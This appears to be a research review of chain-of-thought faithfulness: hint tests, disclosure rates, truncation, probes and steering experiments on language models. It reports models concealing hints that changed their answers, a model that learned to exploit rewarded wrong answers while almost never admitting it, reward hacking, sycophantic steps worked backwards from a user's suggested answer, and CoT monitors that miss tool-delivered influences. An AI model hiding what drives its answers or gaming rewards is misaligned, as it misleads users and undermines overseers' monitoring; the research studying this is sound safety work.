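Models have become much better at writing proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports on the June 2026 round of First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten research-level problems and paid experts to mark the solutions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which lets the same model consult others when it gets stuck, got six or seven. The experts accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws. Fifteen months earlier, the best available model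 had earned a quarter of the marks on a high-school competition, though the two tests are too different to measure the improvement exactly. Some First Proof attempts cost almost $1,000 and still failed.

Models that write better proofs don't necessarily reach fewer right answers by invalid steps. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families on the same 289 questions. The table shows the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that used a shortcut. A different AI model judged each family's solutions, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

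| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Shortcut use has generally fallen, but Claude Opus 4.8 used shortcuts more often than the version before it. The 16% false positive rate that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics is within the range that Dekoninck and colleagues found in mathematics a year earlier. The subjects and definitions differ, but the comparison gives no sign that the gap between right answers and sound solutions has closed.

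This gap is hard to measure without paying experts, because AI graders both accept flawed solutions and reject sound ones. In the USAMO test, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 marks, while the experts gave them 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge used by Mang and colleagues, was much stricter and missed only 9 of 304 false positives, but it also flagged 93 of 555 sound solutions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes expert inspection as the main way to check proofs, even though it is expensive at scale.

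A right answer also makes errors harder for an AI grader to catch. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of flawed mathematics solutions when the final answer was wrong, but 83% when it was right. The paper suggests that question writers check whether a known mistake would still give the right answer, and change the numbers if it would. A test on simplifying fractions, for example, should use 12/24 instead of 16/64.

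## Do models state what influenced their answers?

An expert can find a false step because it is there on the page. An omission is harder to catch. Suppose a question contains a stray remark in favour of option C, and the remark leads a model to choose C. If the model then writes five sensible-looking reasons for C, nothing in the text points to the remark. Researchers get round this by planting the remark themselves. Their method, the hint test, has four steps:

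1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a clue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the clue.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose steps mention the clue / all switched answers

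If a model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions, and its steps mention the clue in 75 of those, the rate is 25%. The other 700 questions don't count, because the clue didn't visibly change the answer. The clue is the only difference between the two runs, so it probably caused most of the switches, although a model's answer can also change by chance.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

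### Notes slipped to reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic ran the test on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained an answer. Others suggested wrongdoing. In one, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and let it decide whether to use it.

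Averaged across hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that involved wrongdoing, such as unauthorised access, Claude's rate was higher, at 41%, and DeepSeek-R1's was lower, at 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

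Anthropic then tested whether an outcome reward would increase disclosure, since a model that relies more on its steps might also write down more of what shapes its answer. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Disclosure at first rose by 63% in relative terms on MMLU and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

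In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer. The hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

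Rewarding only the final answer gives the model no reason to mention the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more generally that statements in a chain of thought usually help the model reach its answer, while naming the hint may not. If that is right, models should write down whatever they need to work through. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a test of this on eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, but when using a hint required nontrivial computation, they wrote the computation out.

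Anthropic acknowledges that the quiz questions in its experiments may also have been too easy to require a chain of thought. The low rates therefore apply to influences that can affect a model's answer without written reasoning. A scheme with many steps would probably leave more traces in the chain of thought. But expert opinions, stereotypes and remembered answers are common influences that don't require written reasoning either.

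Reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers more often than non-reasoning models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

### Which hints go unmentioned

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The five hints that added text produced 10,276 switched answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights, but their rates were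 56.3% and 81.0%.

How often the models disclosed a hint varied widely with the kind of hint. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, the models disclosed this only 35.5% of the time. The rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion, 69.9% for metadata, 77.7% for a note about what an automated grader expected and 79.4% for an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to Young, models tend to mention rule-breaking but leave out social pressure. The wording may also have contributed, because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the unauthorised-access hint told the model to use the information.

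Whether a hint helps or harms may matter even more. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints are harder to study because the model might have reached the same answer without them. But it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the hints probably did affect its reasoning. A user who pastes in a colleague's correct answer and asks for an independent check could therefore get a check influenced by that answer.

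Young also searched both the chains of thought and the final answers for words such as "professor" and "grader". On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. These results don't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in what they tell the user. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so a final answer might omit the hint just because it was short. A keyword in the chain also shows only that the model noticed the hint, not that the hint influenced its answer. Still, anyone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these mentions.

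### Influences that arrive through tools

These hints are all part of the question. A model working as an agent can also be influenced by files or messages it reads with tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FACE-Eval that compares these two sources. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with added text that reveals which side the user is likely to favour. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

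Gema and colleagues required more than a mention. The steps had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. If 50 of 100 answers match the user's preference and the steps state this intention in 30 of them, the rate of "verbalized commitment" is 30/50, or 0.6. The rate of silent tailoring, which they call unverbalised adoption, uses all the answers:

unverbalised adoption = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

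All 15 open-weight models stated the intention less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. As a result, access to the chain of thought clearly helped GPT-5.6-Luna, an AI model monitoring for tailored answers, when the preference was in the user's message, but gave no detectable benefit when the preference came from a tool.

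In some cases, the models may not have mentioned the added material because it didn't influence their answers. Across all the models, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's preference, depending on the condition. Each preference has only two sides, and the test includes users on both, so a model that ignored the user and picked a side at random would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had not committed to a side without the added material. This makes it more likely that the material had some effect, but doesn't show that it determined which side the model took.

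### Seven rates for one model

DeepSeek-R1 appears in four of these studies, and its disclosure rate ranges from under 2% to about 95%.

| Study | Hint | Disclosure by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average of all types | 39% |
| Anthropic | Types suggesting wrongdoing | 19% |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young, one AI judge | Five types, all wrong | 74.8% |
| Young, keywords and a panel of AI judges | The same answers | 94.8% |
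| Cornish and Rogers | A strong harmful hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | under 2% |

The studies differ in their hints, questions and possibly the version of the model. But Young's two rates come from the same answers, so the counting method alone can change the result by 20 points.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to check all 10,276 switched answers for disclosure of the hint. A list of 38 keyword patterns found it in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases without a match raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the steps presented the hint as a reason for the answer, judged that 69.7% did. The keyword rate is doubtful, since Young's separate figures for the five hint types average about 82%. The other two rates agree with their breakdowns.

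The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with keywords and the panel, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The two methods disagreed mostly on cases where a professor had suggested an answer. The first method, keywords and the panel, found disclosure in 97.3% of these cases, and the second, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the first method found disclosure, and in two only the second did. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has carefully analysed the chemistry and that it also arrives at B. The first method counts the mention of the professor as disclosure. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because it classifies the same text as a claim to have reached B independently.

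Young considers both readings defensible, but they answer different questions. In all 10,276 cases, the model gave another answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The stricter label is better for judging whether the explanation is faithful. The mention is enough for a reader who only wants a warning that a professor's opinion may have influenced the answer. Disagreement between methods shows that a rate means little without its definition, but there can still be a fact about what influenced the answer. The disagreement therefore doesn't establish Young's conclusion that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model.

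The stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also makes questionable decisions. In one example, a model writes that D best fits "the expected format", and the judge counts this as a reference to the metadata that gave the answer. Few readers would learn about the metadata from that phrase. Young had no human labels to show how often each method was wrong.

Comparisons within a study can be more reliable than the rates themselves. When Gema and colleagues had a second AI judge score the models' answers, it found higher rates of stated intention for every model, and some models changed rank. The main findings stayed the same: models disclose less when a preference comes through a tool or has to be inferred.

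### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Even a perfect check for whether a chain of thought mentions a hint may not measure whether the explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought must leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across the whole network into a few sentences. An explanation that omits the hint would be incomplete, but what it does include could still be faithful. They support this with three experiments, mostly on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On these models, the ordinary hint test found that roughly 80% or more of the switched answers did not disclose the hint.

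First, they replaced each chain that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the original steps must have mattered. When the hint marked the suggested option with black squares, the dots changed about 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers on one set of questions. When the hint was metadata, they changed none of the 160 usable answers that Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, gave on another set, so those answers didn't need the written steps. The steps therefore mattered in only some of the chains that failed the hint test.

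For the second experiment, they sampled 128 chains for each question and asked how likely a reader would be to find at least one that disclosed the hint among k of them. If n sampled answers switched and c of those disclosed the hint, the measure is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With 10 switched answers and 2 disclosures, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. For a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, extra chains made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

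This conclusion doesn't follow from the rise, because faithful@k goes up with k whenever the model has some chance of disclosing the hint. A model that discloses the hint in a random tenth of its chains will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But random disclosure can explain the different growth if its probability varies by hint. If the chance is one in a thousand for metadata, the model will disclose the hint at least once in 16 attempts less than 2% of the time, and the curve will look flat.

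The paper also attributes missing disclosures to tight limits on length, but its experiment sampled more chains rather than longer ones, so it didn't test whether longer chains disclose more. Anthropic's finding suggests otherwise, since the chains that left out the influence were longer than those that disclosed it. An ordinary user also reads only one chain, so a disclosure that would appear only in a later sample doesn't help them.

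The third experiment is more persuasive. It separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The direct route goes from the hint to the answer, while the indirect route goes through the steps. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original steps) − p(original question, original steps)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted steps) − p(original question, original steps)

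Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and steps, 0.30 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.45 when only the steps come from the hinted run. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. Zaman and Srivastava used only chains that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the steps often carried part of the hint's influence, rather than only justifying an answer the model had already reached. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

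But a chain of thought can steer a model's prediction without faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. One of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples shows how this might happen. After seeing a hint, a model reinterprets an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles, which supports the hinted option. This strange reading may well have led the model to its answer. A reader can see and reject the reading, but won't learn that the model adopted it after seeing a hint.

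Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a hint out of the chain doesn't make the rest of it false. But here the model would have answered differently without the hint, so anyone trying to predict what it will do next time needs to know about the hint more than anything else.

Zaman and Srivastava also checked their AI judge against their own reading of 100 switched answers, a human check that Young's study lacks. Their labels matched the judge's 80% of the time. However, the reported error rates imply that they found disclosure in 16 answers and the judge in 14, with only five in common, so a judge that always answered "no disclosure" would have matched their labels 84% of the time. The judge got the overall rate about right but was poor at classifying individual answers. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the first experiment on chains without any of the hint's words, and the results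 barely changed.

### The case against reading steps as explanations

Barez and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2025, take a harder line. They argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. In their account, a faithful explanation meets four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer really rests on the stated reasoning, and not on some other factor.
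- Completeness: the steps include every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps follow the proper standards of reasoning.

Soundness does not belong on this list, because an accurate account of a bad method, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, is still faithful. Barez and colleagues seem to accept this when they write that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for judging individual chains, is clearer. Its instructions to the AI judge state that a chain with a wrong calculation can still be faithful.

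Completeness is the condition that matters most for the hint test. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include only the critical causes of an answer, so it can leave out other internal computations. A hint that changed the answer is a critical cause. By this definition, an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, even if every step it does include contributed to the answer.

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought "actively misleading" if it argues for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They call a chain with a milder failure partially useful. For example, a model might miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. The written reasoning is wrong, but a reader can notice the change without access to the network.

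They concede briefly to Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests may overstate the problem, but say that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk. They overlook how much the degree matters. Suppose a hint decides 60 of 200 answers, and the chains of thought for the other 140 never mention it. If the model discloses the hint in 70% of those 60 cases, 158 chains don't mention it, and the hint decided the answer in 18 of them, or 11%. If it discloses the hint in only 25%, 185 chains don't mention it, and the hint decided the answer in 45 of them, or 24%. A mention is a useful warning at either rate. The lack of a mention is weak evidence that the hint had no effect, and at the lower rate it is hardly evidence at all, since it only reduces the chance that the hint decided the answer from 30% to 24%.

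Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and estimate that 21.7% depend on the steps reflecting the model's actual computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 do. Both figures are estimates because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. Barez and colleagues still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they want researchers who use them as explanations to test whether the chains are faithful and report the results. Zaman and Srivastava also recommend adding other tests.

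### Training models to disclose

Gema and colleagues tried asking for disclosure directly, by instructing models to attribute relevant information to its source. In seven of the 15 models, this narrowed the difference between how often they silently tailored answers to preferences in the user's message and to preferences from tools, but that was not always an improvement. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the difference narrowed mostly because silent tailoring to preferences in the user's message increased, rather than because it decreased for preferences from tools. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 0.07. Setting GPT-OSS to reason for longer made it state its intention more often in every condition, but the differences remained.

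Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried training instead, in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their method, verbalisation fine-tuning, encourages a model to say in its reasoning steps when it is exploiting a flaw in how it earns its reward. It targets the behaviour Anthropic saw in its experiment with rewarded wrong answers. Zaman and Srivastava object that the test cases were very similar to the training cases, so it is unclear whether the model would also disclose other influences. For example, a model trained on cues involving professors and metadata might learn to mention only those cues.

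Training a model to disclose influences could also lead it to report influences that had no effect, and the standard hint test would miss this. A model that wrote "the professor's opinion influenced me" every time a professor appeared would have a disclosure rate of 100%, because the test includes only switched answers. The statement would still be false whenever the opinion made no difference. Researchers could detect this by also measuring how often the model makes the statement when its answer doesn't switch. A low rate for those answers and a high rate for switched ones would show that the model was distinguishing real influences from irrelevant ones.

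A stock phrase would be less useful if the reward depended on how predictable the explanation made the model's answers. In counterfactual simulation, a reader studies a model's explanation and predicts how the model would answer a changed version of the question. When the professor's opinion determined the answer, an explanation that includes this lets the reader predict that the answer will change if the professor favours B. An explanation that gives only chemistry would lead the reader to predict, wrongly, that the answer will stay the same. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to training. The approach penalises false disclosures as well as omissions, provided that the changed questions also vary details that don't affect the answer. It can reward only what those questions test, however, so a model could still omit an influence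 that nobody thought to vary.

The training algorithm may also matter. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for faithful chain of thought reasoning* compares GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO showed more potential for improving measures of faithfulness, but it was less stable in smaller models.

Developers must also decide which measure of faithfulness to improve. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithMate, a system that can train a model towards either of two kinds. Researchers measure contextual faithfulness by altering the question or the written steps, as in the test with three dots. They measure parametric faithfulness by altering the knowledge stored in the model, for example by making it unlearn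 a step and seeing whether its answer changes. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, gemma-3-4b did relatively well on contextual tests and poorly on parametric ones, while Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite. A developer who trained for one measure and reported only that one could miss a decline in the other.

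## Is the answer settled before the steps are written?

A model that chooses option C because of a hint and then writes five reasons for C may have settled on C before writing the first reason. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. It can also happen without a hint, on any question the model could have answered immediately. The finished text doesn't reveal it, because the steps come before the answer on the page whether or not they influenced it. Researchers have three ways to find out:

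- They cut the chain of thought short, make the model answer at once, and compare this early answer with the one it gives after the full chain.
- They look for the coming answer in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, using a simple classifier called a probe.
- They alter the activations to favour a different answer, and see whether the final answer and the written justification change too.

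Cutting the written reasoning short and probing the model's activations can show that an answer was available early. Altering the activations can also show whether what the probe found affects the final answer.

### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed a truncation test that later studies build on. They had a model with 175 billion weights write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. Most chains were three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time.

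They then plotted how often the early answer matched the final one and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the early answer always matched, so the steps never changed it. The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Area above the curve | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
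| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The steps changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on each of the three sets of school science questions. On LogiQA they changed many answers but hardly raised accuracy.

Reasoning models write much longer chains. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's chains after every sentence and checked its answer at each point. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%. The 32% average hides large differences between tasks. The answer almost never changed when the model had to choose a software tool,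 but it changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions.

An early answer that matches the final one doesn't prove that the remaining steps were useless. The two can match by chance. The later steps may also be a useful check that could have exposed a mistake, as when someone works out a total in their head and then confirms it on paper.

Steps written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. A model might work out an answer internally and then write down the method it used. But if the steps don't affect the answer, we have less reason to expect them to describe how the model reached it.

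### Right answers with nothing written

The most extreme cut removes the whole chain of reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried this on three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), using 250 problems from GSM8K in 11 languages. Without any steps, accuracy on the first attempt was around 20% in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

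When part of the chain remains, a model may simply copy an answer that it has already written there. Liu and colleagues therefore gave less weight to such cases:

score = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here a(r) is the accuracy when the model sees a share r of its chain, and g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the right answer is already visible in the text. If 60% of answers are right halfway through the chain, and the right answer is visible in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. In English, the score was 0.38 for the smallest model and 0.53 for the largest.

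A model that gives a right answer without writing steps could have computed it internally or, since GSM8K is a widely used test, remembered it. To distinguish between these, the researchers took the problems that each model had solved without steps at least once in ten attempts and made two versions of each. In one, they changed a single number so that the old answer became wrong. In the other, they reworded the problem but kept its answer.

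| English problems | 7 billion weights | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed, old answer returns without steps | 31% | 27% | 32% |
| Number changed, old answer returns with steps | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| Reworded, right answer without steps | 70% | 86% | 81% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but computed most. The low rates in the first row only partly support this, because they measure how often a model repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one. A model that gave neither would look as if it had computed the answer. The rewording test shows that the models didn't depend on the exact text, but they could still have stored a solution template.

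The rates may also overstate memorisation. The old answer counted even if it appeared only once in ten attempts, and about 10% of the problems with a changed number had mistakenly been left with the same correct answer. Counting correct answers to the new problems would be more informative.

### Reading the answer before the first step

Forcing an early answer changes the model's task. A probe avoids this because it reads the activations without interrupting the model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five non-reasoning models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion). Every question had a yes-or-no answer, and the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They recorded the activations at that final colon, before the model had written anything.

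They then let the model finish and sorted 500 training questions by whether its final answer was "yes" or "no". They subtracted the "no" group's average activations from the "yes" group's, as Hong and colleagues did with reasoning and memory questions, and used the resulting direction, w, as the probe.

For a new question, the probe predicts "yes" more strongly the closer the activations point in the direction w. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random question the model will answer "yes" above a random one the model will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

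| Task | Example | Probe AUC before any steps | Accuracy gained by writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | "Keeping things clean" | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sports sentences | "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | The order of three books on a shelf | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

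On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and writing steps hardly helped. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the models probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

Even when a probe can read a model's answer early, the steps that follow can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the steps with an ellipsis, the models changed only 2% to 14% of their correct answers about anachronisms, so they usually didn't need the steps to answer. When the researchers instead inserted a chain of thought that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their correct answers.

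A probe can also predict the answer without detecting a decision by the model. A question that puts an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains a strong clue to its answer, and the activations may contain that clue before the model has used it. Nabi's classifier used only the words of the questions and sorted them almost as well as a probe, which shows how easily this can happen. To test whether the direction w affects the model's answer, we have to change the activations along it.

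### Pushing towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues started with questions that a model had answered correctly. As the model answered them again, they added a multiple of w to its activations at every token, a technique called steering that Hong and colleagues also used. A positive multiple pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Strong random pushes changed answers about half the time, as would happen if the model were guessing.

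The researchers then looked at how the models justified their new, wrong answers. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model stated a true fact and answered correctly without steering. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and drew the wrong conclusion from that. The conclusion follows from the premise, so a reader who had never heard of Messi would find nothing wrong.

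In another question, the model was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, then asked whether a statement saying so was plausible. When pushed towards "no", it correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest, then concluded that the statement was implausible. Any careful reader can see that this conclusion contradicts the facts the model had just repeated.

Cox and colleagues emphasise these two patterns, but a third pattern was more common in a random sample of 200 justifications that an AI judge had sorted.

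| Premises | Conclusion | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false | Follows | 47 |
| All true | Doesn't follow | 40 |
| At least one false | Doesn't follow | 108 |
| All true | Follows | 5 |

The judge must have mislabelled the five justifications in the last row, since every answer was wrong. When it sorted the same 200 again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label. More than half had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and this pattern became more common as the steering grew stronger. Steering therefore seems to have damaged the models' reasoning in many cases. The 47 justifications with a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it are better evidence that a model can build an argument for an answer imposed on it.

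Even in those cases, it is unclear when the push had its effect. The researchers kept applying it while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have made "yes" or "no" more likely at that moment, whatever the model had written before. This could easily explain the limes example. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest stopping the push before the answer begins.

The results may not apply to reasoning models either. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tested, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly changed the model's answers even on that task. The researchers suggest that such models determine more of the answer while writing, perhaps because reinforcement learning trains the chain of thought to be useful.

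### Working backwards from 4

In steering experiments, researchers impose the answer. A user's suggestion can have a similar effect, and Anthropic's researchers traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have got 4 when working it out by hand. As in the earlier cosine example, the model couldn't easily do the calculation.

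The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The researchers found that its network had calculated this number from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by the 5 it would later multiply by. When they suppressed the internal features for the 4, the 5 or the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one.

The model's written steps matched its computation when it found the square root of 0.64, and it still got 8 for the square root of 64 when the user suggested a different value. On the cosine problem, a hint test would show that the user's suggestion changed the answer. The internal evidence also shows how the suggestion led to a false intermediate result. The researchers chose both problems with a good idea of what they would find, so the cases show that written steps can match the computation or be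 shaped by a suggested answer, but not how often each happens.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of text written to reach a fixed answer. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to play someone of about 13 who makes one plausible mistake and reaches a given wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons and her husband gives her 5 more. She uses 3 to taste her stew and has 12 left for the table. The package must have held 10 spoons, but the target answer was 4. The model set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10, then wrote that because she had used 3 of her original spoons, the package held 10 − 6 = 4.

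Nothing justifies subtracting 6, so the trick is easy to spot. An AI judge scored 26,584 such solutions for realism. It gave 23.8% the lowest score, used mainly for forced or incoherent steps like these, and 67.3% the highest, meaning that the mistake looked natural. These rates suggest that a model can often write natural-looking steps to an answer chosen in advance, though they don't show how often models fit their steps to an answer without being told to.

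### What difficulty changes

Most of the evidence that answers are settled before the steps are written comes from questions a model can answer without much work. Theorems about transformers without written steps imply that some problems need more computation than the network can do in one pass. If a model solves such a problem by writing a chain of thought, some of the computation must depend on the written text. The model may favour an answer at the start, but it can't yet have worked out the solution. If this is right, models should depend more on their steps as problems get harder.

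Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition, where they could control the difficulty. They gave models between 2 and 16 numbers to add, each with two or three digits, and compared the answers with and without written steps. Writing steps changed more answers on harder sums, and fewer in larger models at any given difficulty. Similarly, on seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing steps changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of one with 175 billion.

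The models that Liu and colleagues tested could rarely give the right answer to harder mathematics problems before it appeared in their written reasoning. On AIME problems in English, the smallest model scored 0.03 for such early answers, compared with 0.38 on the school problems. The largest scored 0.06, compared with 0.53. Part of this drop must come from the models solving fewer AIME problems overall, since the score depends on accuracy.

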